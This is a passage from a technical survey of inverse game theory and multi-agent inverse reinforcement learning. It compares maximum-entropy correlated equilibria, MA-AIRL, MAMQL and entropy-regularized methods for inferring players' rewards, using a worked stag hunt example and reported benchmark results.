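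Waugh and colleagues avoid this because they use the record to restrict the prediction before maximizing entropy. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) avoids it by estimating the equilibrium along with the payoffs, for two players with two actions each. In a coordination game, the correlated equilibria are the mixtures of five extreme ones. For the true stag hunt these are always stag, always hare, uniform play, and two that divide the probability equally among three outcomes, each leaving out one of the mismatches. The estimator fits the mixing weights and the payoffs together by maximum likelihood. On the always-hare record it could put all the weight on always hare, which fits perfectly for every *x* above 1 and so doesn't determine *x*.

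They tested the estimator on 2,000 draws from the maximum-entropy equilibrium of a simulated traffic game. Its average error in the payoff weights was 0.017, compared with 0.111 for an older linear program by Bestick and colleagues. That program is also called inverse correlated equilibrium, but it only requires the observed frequencies to satisfy the equilibrium conditions approximately. In a plain game of Chicken the gap was smaller, 0.084 against 0.126. Real drivers would be a harder test because they may not play any correlated equilibrium.

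### Reading utilities off the multipliers

Where do the rewards come from in Waugh and colleagues' method, if it only chooses a distribution? Maximizing entropy under constraints has a dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Here the multipliers for a switch *f* form a vector λ_f with one entry per feature, and the prediction takes the form

$$\hat\sigma(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_f r_f(a)\cdot\lambda_f\Big),$$

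where *r*_f(*a*) is the change in features that switch *f* would bring at outcome *a*. Each λ_f acts like a set of reward weights, and an outcome gets a low probability if the players would regret it under those weights.

But each switch has its own vector λ_f, while the players are supposed to share one *w*. Waugh and colleagues combine the vectors by allowing small violations of the constraints, with a penalty of *C* per unit. This caps the total size of the multipliers at *C*. Dividing each vector's size by *C* gives something like a probability, and they estimate *w* as the average of the λ_f weighted by these probabilities. They advise setting *C* to at least the sum of the absolute values of the true weights, so that the true weights are not excluded.

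For the hunters that sum is 3. With *C* = 3 and the always-hare record, the only nonzero multipliers belong to the two switches from stag to hare, and both equal (1.5, 0). The estimated weights are 1.5 for a hare and 0 for a shared stag. For any other *C* they are *C*/2 and 0. The record contains no information about the value of a shared stag, and the analyst chose *C*, so neither weight is much evidence of what the hunters value. The predicted behavior is more sensible. Each hunter goes for hare with probability 0.82 at *C* = 3, and this probability approaches 1 as *C* grows.

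The paper guarantees that, with enough data, the prediction's regret under the true weights exceeds the players' own regret by at most a small amount. It does not prove that the estimated weights are close to the true ones.

### Seven drivers going home

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes, giving 16,384 joint outcomes. The features are travel time, distance, gas and time spent standing still, and the drivers care mostly about time and a little about gas. Their behavior came from an approximate correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff, a utilitarian selection rule that differs from the method's maximum-entropy rule.

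The three baselines were a direct estimate of the outcome frequencies, a logistic model in which an outcome's probability depends on its utilities, and a single-agent maximum-entropy method applied to each driver separately. With few observations, the new method had the lowest log-loss, and it came close to its best result after only 16. The direct estimate overtook it after about 10,000. The new method needs few observations because it uses the data only through the regret vectors, which contain 336 numbers for 84 possible switches and four features.

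They then changed the game and predicted the new behavior from the old record, which the direct estimate can't do at all.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Gas matters more to drivers | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

For comparison, the true behavior has a loss of about 2.7 in these games, and Waugh and colleagues report about 6.8 for uniform guessing. The last figure is puzzling because a uniform guess over 16,384 outcomes has a loss of 9.7 in natural logarithms and 14 in bits, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute numbers. The experiment also measured only predictions, not how well the method recovered the drivers' preferences about time and gas. The drivers were close to a correlated equilibrium, as the method assumes, but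 drivers in a real city might not be.

The transfer step needs a separate assumption that if play has low regret in the old game under some weights, play in the new game will also have low regret under those weights. A change of convention would satisfy this assumption. For example, if the hunters switched from hare to stag when a new path opened, their regret would be zero before and after.

### Games with many steps

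*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) extends the entropy rule to games with a fixed number of steps by maximizing causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty about each joint action given only the states and actions so far. Ordinary conditional entropy would let the prediction depend on future states, which the players haven't seen, and joint entropy would also count the randomness of the environment.

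A direct formulation has a variable for every sequence of states and actions, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the game. The algorithm instead works backward from the last step. In each state, it adds the players' expected future payoffs to their immediate ones, then finds the correlated equilibrium that maximizes current entropy plus expected future entropy.

To test the rule as a predictor, they generated 100 random games for each setting, computed seven equilibria of each game, and used each equilibrium to predict the other six. The seven included the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, the best one for a given player and the worst one for a given player. With four players, the maximum-entropy equilibrium had an average log-loss of 3.48 bits. The others ranged from 4.18 to 5.93 bits, worse than the 4 bits of a uniform guess over the 16 joint actions, even though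 the outcomes to which they gave zero probability were excluded. The equilibrium with the largest total payoff gave zero probability to outcomes that occurred 17.6% of the time.

A nearly correct selection assumption can still predict better than maximum entropy. In the three-player games, when the players chose the equilibrium that maximizes player 1's payoff, assuming they chose the one that maximizes player 1's lead over player 2 gave a loss of 1.90 bits, against 1.95 for maximum entropy. So knowing how the players select helped little here, and a wrong guess increased the loss a lot.

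All of this assumes the rewards are known. Ziebart and colleagues leave the case of unknown rewards to future work, so their algorithm predicts play but doesn't by itself infer the players' rewards.

### When compatible utilities are easy to compute

If the analyst drops the entropy rule and wants only some utilities that fit, the inverse problem is a linear program. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) starts from an exact correlated equilibrium and looks for payoffs under which no player gains by disobeying their recommended action. For a fixed distribution, these conditions are linear in the payoffs. The program is hard to solve because of its size, since even thirty drivers choosing between two roads have over a billion joint actions.

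But a driver's delay depends only on the road and on how many others take it, which leaves 60 unknown numbers. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that the program is then small enough to solve in polynomial time if the distribution has a compact description and one can efficiently compute the probability of each payoff-relevant event, such as "twelve drivers are on this road". A step-by-step count over the drivers computes these probabilities efficiently. The result also applies to games on a network, where each player's payoff depends only on the neighbors, and to several other common families. It covers Nash equilibria as well.

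The analyst still has to choose among the payoffs that fit the observed play. Requiring the unknown payoffs to sum to 1 rules out zero payoffs, but in a game on a network, equal payoffs for every outcome still satisfy this constraint. A suggested remedy is to choose the non-negative payoffs with the highest entropy, but this can't work because numbers with a fixed sum have the highest entropy when they are all equal. For the always-hare record, this method would assign a hunter a payoff of 1/4 for every outcome.

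Data from related games help more. If the players keep the same utilities while the game changes, for instance because some roads close on some days, the analyst can combine the constraints from each day in one program, which can only shrink the set of compatible payoffs. The analyst must know how the game is built to do this. If the analyst also doesn't know which players affect one another's payoffs, Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that finding a compatible structure and payoffs together is NP-hard, even if each game has only three candidate networks.

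## Logistic stochastic best response in adversarial reward learning

The maximum-entropy rule picks one correlated equilibrium without explaining how players would reach it. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) starts with an explanation, in which players take turns and each responds to the others' latest actions by a logistic rule. In any finite game, this process has a single long-run distribution of joint actions, so it gives one prediction even when the game has many Nash equilibria. The algorithm built on it, MA-AIRL, uses neural networks and doesn't need a model of how the environment responds to actions.

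### Players who take turns

In a one-shot game, the players start from any joint action and revise their choices one at a time in a fixed order. On player *i*'s turn, the others' current actions are *a*₋ᵢ, and the player chooses *a*ᵢ with probability

$$P_i(a_i\mid a_{-i})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\beta R_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)}.$$

In a quantal response equilibrium, players respond only to average payoffs, but here each player responds to the others' actual actions. Every action has a nonzero probability, so one round of turns can lead from any joint action to any other. This guarantees a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting point. Yu and colleagues call this distribution the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE).

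Game theorists had already studied this process. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) analyze a version in which a randomly chosen player moves at each step in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*. They propose its long-run distribution as a solution concept, partly because every game has exactly one. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls this distribution the "logit equilibrium".

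The hunters' long-run behavior has an exact formula because the stag hunt is a potential game. This means there is a function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever a single player switches actions, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. In the stag hunt, Φ is 1 when the hunters choose the same animal and 0 when they don't. The long-run probability of a joint action is proportional to exp(βΦ), which at β = 3 gives 47.6% for both stag, 47.6% for both hare and 2.4% for each mismatch. This distribution is also a correlated equilibrium, since a hunter who knows only their own choice should expect the partner to match it 95% of the time.

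If the hunters in this model alternate turns, each copies the partner's last choice with probability 0.953, so they hunt one animal for about 21 turns on average before switching to the other. At β = 10 an average run lasts about 22,000 turns, so an observer could easily mistake one run for a permanent habit. Auletta and colleagues prove that in two-player coordination games the time to approach the long-run distribution grows exponentially with β. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) reports the same growth for certain potential games. When players are nearly rational, the long-run distribution may therefore describe a mixture that no realistic record would contain.

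LSBRE also selects between the two pure equilibria. If a shared stag is worth *x*, the long-run odds of a shared stag against a shared hare are exp(β(*x* − 2)) to 1. At β = 3, the pair hunts stag together 95% of the time if *x* = 3 but only 17% of the time if *x* = 1.5. As Auletta and colleagues recount, Blume showed that for large β the process concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in these symmetric games is the one where a player loses more by deviating alone. With the true payoffs, a player loses 1 by deviating alone from either equilibrium, so the two tie.

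### When the order of turns matters

The formula works because the hunters' logistic rules are compatible, meaning that one joint distribution has both rules as its conditional probabilities. Yu and colleagues note that this holds when all the players share one reward, and it also holds in every potential game. When the rules are incompatible, the long-run distribution still exists, but it depends on the order of turns and no longer has the rules as its conditionals.

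Matching pennies shows how much this can matter. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Auletta and colleagues show that with randomly chosen movers the long-run distribution is uniform at every β. With a fixed order, recorded after each full round, the last mover nearly always gets their way. Suppose an analyst now takes the conditional probabilities in such a record for logistic replies with β = 3 and reads off the rewards:

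| Who moves | Long-run play | Inferred for player 1 (truth: matching is better by 2) | Inferred for player 2 (truth: differing is better by 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random player | All four outcomes equally likely | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Player 1, then player 2 | Coins differ 99.8% of the time | Differing is better by 2 | Differing is better by 2 |
| Player 2, then player 1 | Coins match 99.8% of the time | Matching is better by 2 | Matching is better by 2 |

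The analyst infers the last mover's reward correctly but gets the first mover's backwards. Yu and colleagues cite earlier results in which conflicting rules cause little error if they are learned from a large enough dataset. Such rules nearly agree because they describe the same data, but the two rules in matching pennies come from opposed rewards, so they conflict no matter how much data there is.

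### Games with many steps

For a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, Yu and colleagues define the equilibrium by working backward. At the last step, the players face a one-shot game in each state. At an earlier step *t*, the value to player *i* of a joint action *a* is the immediate reward plus what follows:

$$Q_i^t(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_i^{t+1}(\cdot\mid s')\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{t+1}}\,Q_i^{t+1}(s',a')\Big].$$

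The players then take turns making logistic choices with *Q*ᵢ in place of *R*ᵢ, and the long-run distribution in each state becomes the joint policy π for that step. The entropy term 𝓗 rewards a player for keeping future choices random. From here on, Yu and colleagues set β = 1. This only changes the units, so the hunters' payoffs would be three times as large.

Their first theorem shows that this assumes a player who sees the others' current actions before choosing. Given the others' behavior, the logistic conditionals maximize that player's expected reward plus entropy. The entropy is therefore the randomness left in the player's choice once the others' actions are known. Read literally, the recursion instead uses the overall entropy of the player's choice, which is larger when actions are correlated. For the hunters' long-run mixture at β = 3, the conditional entropy is 0.19 and the overall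 entropy is 0.69.

### Fitting each player's reply

To infer rewards, one would like to choose parameters ω that make the recorded joint actions as probable as possible. This is usually intractable because the long-run distribution has no general formula. Yu and colleagues instead maximize the pseudolikelihood, a substitute that the statistician Besag introduced in 1975. It multiplies together the probability of each player's action given everyone else's:

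$$\max_{\omega}\;\sum_{\text{records}}\sum_t\sum_i \log \pi_i^t\big(a_i^t\mid a_{-i}^t,s^t;\omega_i\big).$$

Each factor involves only one player's alternatives, so the equilibrium never has to be computed. The paper's second theorem states that, with enough data, maximizing the product of these factors gives the same reward estimate as maximizing the full likelihood, provided that the records are independent draws from the LSBRE. The proof also requires the conditionals of the joint distribution to equal the logistic rules, so it covers rewards that make those rules compatible but not matching pennies.

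If the condition fails, the two objectives can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the analyst knows β = 3 and every payoff except *x*. Under the full likelihood, the probability of the hare pair falls as *x* rises, so a record in which both hunters always choose hare pushes the estimate of *x* down without limit. But the pseudolikelihood of that record doesn't depend on *x*, because neither hunter ever faces a partner hunting stag. The approximation drops the assumption about which equilibrium the hunters prefer and leaves *x* undetermined, which is the better result here.

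### Two networks for each player

In a large game even one player's conditional is hard to compute, because it depends on future values. MA-AIRL gets around this with adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues adapt from a single-agent method. Each player has a policy network *q*ᵢ that acts in the environment and a discriminator that tries to tell the policy's behavior from the record. The discriminator has to take the form

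$$D_i=\frac{\exp f_i}{\exp f_i+q_i(a_i\mid s)},$$

where *D*ᵢ is the estimated probability that an action came from the record and *f*ᵢ is a learned function. The algorithm alternates between improving the discriminators and training each policy on the reward log *D*ᵢ − log(1 − *D*ᵢ), which simplifies to *f*ᵢ − log *q*ᵢ. Each policy therefore maximizes *f*ᵢ plus its own entropy.

When the policies reproduce the record, no discriminator can beat a guess of 1/2. Putting *D*ᵢ = 1/2 into the formula gives *f*ᵢ = log *q*ᵢ, the log-probability of the demonstrator's action. That measures how good an action is relative to the player's other options in the same state, and it isn't yet a reward. Yu and colleagues therefore split it:

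$$f_i(s,a,s')=g_i(s,a)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The reward estimate is *g*ᵢ, and the potential *h*ᵢ is meant to absorb the ambiguity between valuing a state and valuing the states it leads to. But the split between *g*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ isn't unique when *g*ᵢ may depend on the action. If a player's own action determines the next state, any *h*ᵢ has a matching *g*ᵢ, as in the single-agent result of Cao and colleagues.

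In Yu and colleagues' published algorithm, the discriminator takes the state, the player's own action and the next state as inputs, and *g*ᵢ takes only the state and the player's own action. But in the theory, rewards depend on everyone's actions. The policies also choose actions independently in each state, so they can't produce the hunters' correlated mixture. If each policy chose stag half the time, each of the four outcomes would occur in a quarter of hunts.

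### Three simulated tasks

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents must reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker helps a listener find the right landmark. The third task is the keep-away game that Fu and colleagues used, except that the adversary has to work out where the agent is heading. Yu and colleagues trained demonstrators on the true rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. The baseline was MA-GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates behavior without MA-AIRL's special discriminator.

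In navigation, the demonstrators scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and random play −391. In communication, both methods nearly matched the demonstrators. The keep-away tests paired one learned player with one demonstrator. The learned agent did about as well as the demonstrator agent (−6.79 against −6.80). The demonstrator agent scored −7.37 against the learned adversary, worse than it did against the demonstrator adversary. The demonstrator adversary may therefore not have been playing a best response, although the gap is less than twice the reported spread across training runs.

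They also compared the inferred rewards with the true ones, using the ordinary linear correlation and a rank correlation, which checks only whether the two rewards put outcomes in the same order:

| Task | MA-GAIL, linear | MA-AIRL, linear | MA-GAIL, rank | MA-AIRL, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away (average of the two players) | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

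In navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and fell during training, as expected, since its discriminator approaches 1/2 everywhere and becomes uninformative. Incompatible rewards alone can't explain the lower correlations in keep-away, because MA-GAIL's correlations were lower there too.

MA-AIRL is more than seven years old, and Haynam and colleagues' 2025 method, described below, beat it by a wide margin. *DIML* (2026), which infers the rule that turns players' actions into payoffs, still cites MA-AIRL as an adversarial method that scales to high-dimensional problems.

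### Hunters who choose independently

Yu and colleagues' theory assumes that players react to one another's actual actions, but many records come from players who choose at the same moment, as the hunters do. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper but uses only the formulas above, shows what MA-AIRL's objective would lead us to infer from such records.

If the players act independently in a state, the probability of player *i*'s action given the others' actions is just π_i(*a*ᵢ). The pseudolikelihood is highest when the logistic rule reproduces that probability for every *a*₋ᵢ. Taking logarithms gives, for a one-shot game,

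$$\hat R_i(a_i,a_{-i})=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_i(a_i)+c_i(a_{-i}).$$

The term *c*ᵢ can be any function of the others' actions, and the player can't affect it. So the inferred reward ranks the player's actions by how often they occur, and the ranking is the same whatever the others do.

In the noisy record, the inferred advantage of hare is (1/3) log(0.929/0.071) = 0.86, whether the partner hunts hare or stag. Against a hare hunter the true advantage is 1, so the error is small. Against a stag hunter, stag is actually better by 1, so the inferred advantage has the wrong sign. Under the inferred rewards, hare is the best choice whatever the partner does, so there is no longer a coordination problem. If the analyst knows every payoff except *x*, the pseudolikelihood estimate for a shared stag is 0.14 instead of 2.

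A test of fit would not expose the error, because the inferred payoffs have an LSBRE that reproduces the noisy record exactly. A correlation would not expose it either. If we leave out the arbitrary term *c*ᵢ, the linear correlation between a hunter's inferred and true payoffs over the hunts in that record is as high as 0.85, because hunts in which the partner goes for stag are rare. MA-AIRL achieved about the same correlation in the cooperative tasks, where Yu and colleagues compared whole trajectories.

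The result depends on the reward network's inputs and on whether the hunters actually take turns. The table gives the inferred advantage of stag over hare at β = 3. The true advantage is +1 if the partner hunts stag and −1 if the partner hunts hare.

| Record | Reward sees both actions, partner hunts stag | Reward sees both actions, partner hunts hare | Reward sees only the hunter's own action |
|---|---|---|---|
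| Long-run mixture of turn-taking hunters | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Independent hunters, hare with probability 0.929 | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Hunters who always choose hare | Undetermined | Falls until a penalty stops it | Falls until a penalty stops it |

When the hunters take turns choosing and the learned reward depends on both actions, the method recovers their true incentives. The printed algorithm's reward omits the partner's action, and with it the hunters look indifferent even in this ideal data, because each hunts stag half the time. When the hunters choose independently, adding the partner's action to the reward changes nothing, because the error comes from the method's assumption about how they choose.

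Sequential play can make the method work in a longer game. If the state records where the partner is heading, a hunter can respond to the partner by responding to the state. A reward that depends on the state and the hunter's own action can then make stag worth hunting once the partner has set off for it. This may partly explain why MA-AIRL did well in the navigation task, where the agents' positions change gradually. The independence problem remains for decisions the players make simultaneously within a step.

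### Does MA-AIRL need a unique equilibrium?

MA-AIRL doesn't require the game to have a unique Nash equilibrium, so Fu and colleagues are wrong to say it requires a unique equilibrium if they mean a Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt has three Nash equilibria but only one LSBRE for each β, and MA-AIRL recovers the hunters' true incentives from a record of LSBRE play. Every finite game has a unique LSBRE once β and the order of turns are fixed, so an analyst doesn't have to check for uniqueness. Yu and colleagues assume that the demonstrators' policies "form a unique LSBRE", but the demanding part of this assumption is that the demonstrators play the LSBRE at all, which hunters who have permanently settled on hare don't do.

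Fu and colleagues' warning does apply to the training process. MA-AIRL's policies respond to one another and choose independently, so with a reward like the true stag hunt payoffs they could end up at any of several quantal response equilibria (a later section covers when there is only one). If they drift toward choosing stag while the recorded players choose hare, the discriminator will push down the reward for stag, much as happens with a solver that returns the wrong equilibrium. Yu and colleagues initialize their policies by directly imitating the recorded play to save training time. This probably also keeps the policies near the recorded equilibrium, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Later variants of MA-AIRL add a hidden variable to handle demonstrations that come from several equilibria.

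### Responding to expected rewards

The independent hunters call for a model in which players respond to what the others do on average. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, use one in their method, MAMQL. For each agent they learn a value function that averages over the other agents' policies:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta\bar Q_i(s,a_i)\big).$$

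This is the quantal response condition. Haynam and colleagues attribute it to Yu and colleagues, who define it only as background to LSBRE.

Like IESAR, MAMQL then solves a separate single-agent problem for each player. It uses IQ-Learn, an existing method that needs no discriminator. It fits the averaged values to the recorded behavior and subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get an averaged reward. Another network learns a reward for joint actions whose average over the other agents' policies equals that averaged reward.

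For the noisy hunters at β = 3, this model gives one equation:

$$0.929\,\big[R(\text{hare},\text{hare})-R(\text{stag},\text{hare})\big]+0.071\,\big[R(\text{hare},\text{stag})-R(\text{stag},\text{stag})\big]=0.857.$$

If hare is worth 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0, the equation becomes 1 − 0.071*x* = 0.857, so *x* is 2, the true value. The same record and β gave *x* = 0.14 under the turn-taking assumption.

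This success relies on knowing the other payoffs. Bergerault and colleagues show that, in general, a logistic player with *n* actions facing a fixed opponent supplies at most *n* − 1 equations about the reward's unknown weights. A hunter with two actions supplies one, which is enough for *x* alone. If all four payoffs are unknown, many solutions fit, and MAMQL chooses among them with a penalty on the reward. If the penalty favors the smallest sum of squared payoffs, hare is better than stag by 0.92 against a hare hunter and by 0.07 against a stag hunter, so the inferred game again has no coordination problem.

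The estimate of *x* is also sensitive to error, because the partner hunts stag in only 7.1% of hunts and any error in the averaged reward is divided by 0.071. Assuming β = 2 gives *x* = −4, and assuming β = 4 gives *x* = 5.

Haynam and colleagues compared MAMQL with other methods on three tasks. In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own color for 1 point each, or purple gems worth six times as much, which they can collect only by standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In the driving task, four cars cross an intersection. The table gives average returns (for each agent in Gems). "IQ-Learn, joint" is a version of IQ-Learn whose value function takes the other agents' actual actions as input.

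| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, joint | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Direct imitation | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

The comparison between MAMQL and IQ-Learn, joint is the most informative about the assumption, because the methods differ mainly in whether the value function averages over the other agents' actions or uses their actual ones. MAMQL was better in all three tasks and reached a good policy in 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for IQ-Learn, joint. MA-AIRL did worse than direct imitation in Gems and driving, which suggests that its training failed, so it is hard to draw conclusions about LSBRE from its scores.

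Gems resembles the stag hunt, since the purple gems give a reward only if both agents go for them. But Haynam and colleagues trained the Gems demonstrators with an extra bonus for approaching purple gems. The demonstrations therefore don't test what MAMQL would infer from two agents that had settled for collecting gems of their own color.

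## Entropy-regularized games and the uniqueness of equilibrium

When a game has several Nash equilibria, an analyst may not be able to tell which one the players reached. Freihaut and Ramponi propose to remove this ambiguity by adding an entropy bonus to each player's reward, which rewards players for randomizing their choices. They state that the quantal response equilibrium is then unique, but the hunters' game at β = 3 has more than one. Much of their method still works, because it infers rewards from the observed equilibrium without computing one.

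### From choice frequencies to average rewards

Let players 1 and 2 have strategies μ and ν, actions *a* and *b*, and entropy weight λ = 1/β. Player 1 maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,b_t)-\lambda\log\mu(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The best reply to ν is the logistic rule, applied to long-run values averaged over ν. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)R(s,a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\nu}(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

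where *V* is player 1's value and *P*^ν gives the transition probabilities averaged over the opponent's play. The left side is the reward of action *a* averaged the same way. This is the single-agent formula of Cao and colleagues, applied to the induced decision problem.

In a one-shot game, *V* is an unknown constant. For the noisy hunters, who choose hare with probability 0.929 at β = 3, the right side is *V* − 0.02 for hare and *V* − 0.88 for stag. Setting *V* = 1.02 gives the true averages, 1 and 0.14, but any other *V* fits equally well. So the record determines only that hare is worth 0.86 more than stag on average.

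To get rewards for joint actions, call the right side of the formula *K*(*s*, *a*). A reward fits the observed play exactly when, for some *V*,

$$R(s,a,b)=\frac{1}{\nu(b\mid s)}\Big[K(s,a)-\sum_{b'\ne b}\nu(b'\mid s)R(s,a,b')\Big].$$

The analyst can freely choose *V* and the rewards against all but one of the opponent's actions, and the formula then gives the reward against the remaining action. The formula divides by the probability of that action, which is never zero because a logistic player gives every action some probability.

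### How errors grow

In practice the analyst estimates μ, ν and the transitions *P* from data. Freihaut and Ramponi show that every reward that fits the true problem has a counterpart that fits the estimated one, and bound the distance between them by

$$\frac{2}{\nu(b\mid s)\,\hat\nu(b\mid s)}\Big(\lambda\,\big|\log\mu(a\mid s)-\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big|+\gamma\max_{b'}\Big|\sum_{s'}V(s')(P-\hat P)(s'\mid s,a,b')\Big|+R_{\max}\lVert\nu-\hat\nu\rVert_1\Big).$$

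The term with ν is new compared with the single-agent problem, since the estimate of player 1's reward now depends on how well the analyst knows player 2. The proof omits the effect of a wrong estimate of ν on the averaged transitions, which adds at most γ max|*V*| ‖ν − ν̂‖₁ inside the brackets. The bound is otherwise looser than necessary, because more careful algebra requires only one of the two divisions. For a partner who hunts stag 7.1% of the time, removing the extra division reduces the factor multiplying an error from about 400 to about 28.

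The sample bound assumes that the analyst can query a simulator for any state and joint action, and that no player uses any action with probability below Δ_min. The number of samples is then, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}.$$

The factor γ² can't be right for the part of the data used to estimate the strategies, because it would mean that a one-shot game needs no data. The factor 1/Δ_min⁴ matters more. It is 16 for hunters who toss coins and about 40,000 for the noisy hunters. At β = 10, hunters settled on hare go for stag about once in 22,000 hunts, so the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. A large λ raises Δ_min, although an appendix remark suggests that a small λ helps here. With more than two players, |*A*||*B*| becomes a product over all players, so the bound grows exponentially with their number.

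### Noisy demonstrators against exact ones

Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their experiment, replacing the Nash observations with observations of demonstrators in a quantal response equilibrium and keeping the game and the rest of the procedure the same. The inferred rewards no longer created new pure equilibria, and their linear and rank correlations with the true rewards were both markedly higher.

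The hunters show why. Let *h* be the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare, and *k* the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag. Both are truly 1. The always-hare record implied only that *h* is at least 0. The noisy record gives the equation that MAMQL relies on, which in these terms is

$$0.929\,h-0.071\,k=0.86.$$

Suppose the analyst also knows that no payoff exceeds 2 in absolute value, so that *k* lies between −4 and 4. Then *h* must lie between 0.62 and 1.23. Hare is therefore a strictly better reply to a hare hunter under every reward that fits, so no equilibrium can have one hunter on each animal. But *k* can still have either sign, so the stag equilibrium may disappear.

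Without that limit on payoffs, new equilibria can appear. For example, *h* = −1 and *k* = −25 very nearly satisfy the equation, and each hunter then wants to hunt whatever the partner isn't hunting. Noisy play means that such a reward has to be extreme, but doesn't rule it out.

The experiment also contains a selection assumption. Freihaut and Ramponi found each equilibrium by having the players respond repeatedly to each other's strategies until nothing changed. The logistic formula for the first round of that game, the battle of the sexes, has three solutions once β exceeds about 0.81, and the equilibrium reached then depends on the starting strategies. They don't report the λ they used, so it is unclear whether the demonstrators had one equilibrium available or three.

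### Three equilibria at β = 3

Let the hunters choose stag with probabilities *p* and *q*. For hunter 1, stag is worth 2*q* and hare is worth 1, so

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(2q-1))},$$

and the same holds with *p* and *q* exchanged. Each hunter chooses stag more often the more often the partner does. If *p* were larger than *q*, hunter 2 would face the keener partner and would have to be the keener one, a contradiction. So *p* = *q*, and every equilibrium solves

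$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(2p-1))}.$$

The equation always has the solution *p* = 1/2. Its right side is an S-shaped curve in *p*, with slope β/2 at that point. When β ≤ 2, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and meets it only once. When β > 2, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at *p* = 1/2 and crosses it again on each side, which adds two more solutions.

| β | Probability of stag in equilibrium |
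|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.5, 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.007, 0.5, 0.993 |

At β = 3, the entropy-regularized game still has a noisy version of each of the hunters' three Nash equilibria. A hunter's average true payoff per hunt is 0.94 at the first and 1.80 at the last.

### Where uniqueness is proved

Freihaut and Ramponi take the claim from Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), who study networks of players in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*. Each player has a two-player game with every neighbor and uses the same strategy in all of them. The payoffs of all players, suitably weighted, always add up to zero. They prove that these games have exactly one quantal response equilibrium if every player's noise level *T* (which is λ, or 1/β) is positive. For arbitrary games they prove only that at least one exists.

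Their argument shows what goes wrong in the stag hunt. They model players who learn by a smooth version of Q-learning, and they track the distance *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from an equilibrium *p* to the current strategies *x*:

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,x)=\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-p_i)\cdot\big[r_i(x_{-i})-r_i(p_{-i})\big]-\sum_i w_iT_i\big[D(p_i\|x_i)+D(x_i\|p_i)\big].$$

Here *r*ᵢ lists the expected rewards of player *i*'s actions, and *w*ᵢ is the player's weight. The first sum measures how the players' strategies affect one another's incentives. It cancels in a zero-sum network, leaving only the noise term, so the distance always shrinks. If *x* were a second equilibrium, play would stay there and the distance could not shrink, so the equilibrium is unique.

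In the stag hunt the first sum doesn't cancel. If the hunters' probabilities of stag differ from the equilibrium by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the sum equals 4Δ₁Δ₂, which is at most 2(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). The noise term is at least (4/β)(Δ₁² + Δ₂²), so it outweighs the first sum for every β up to 2, the threshold in the table. For larger β, a hunter's incentive to match the partner can outweigh the noise term.

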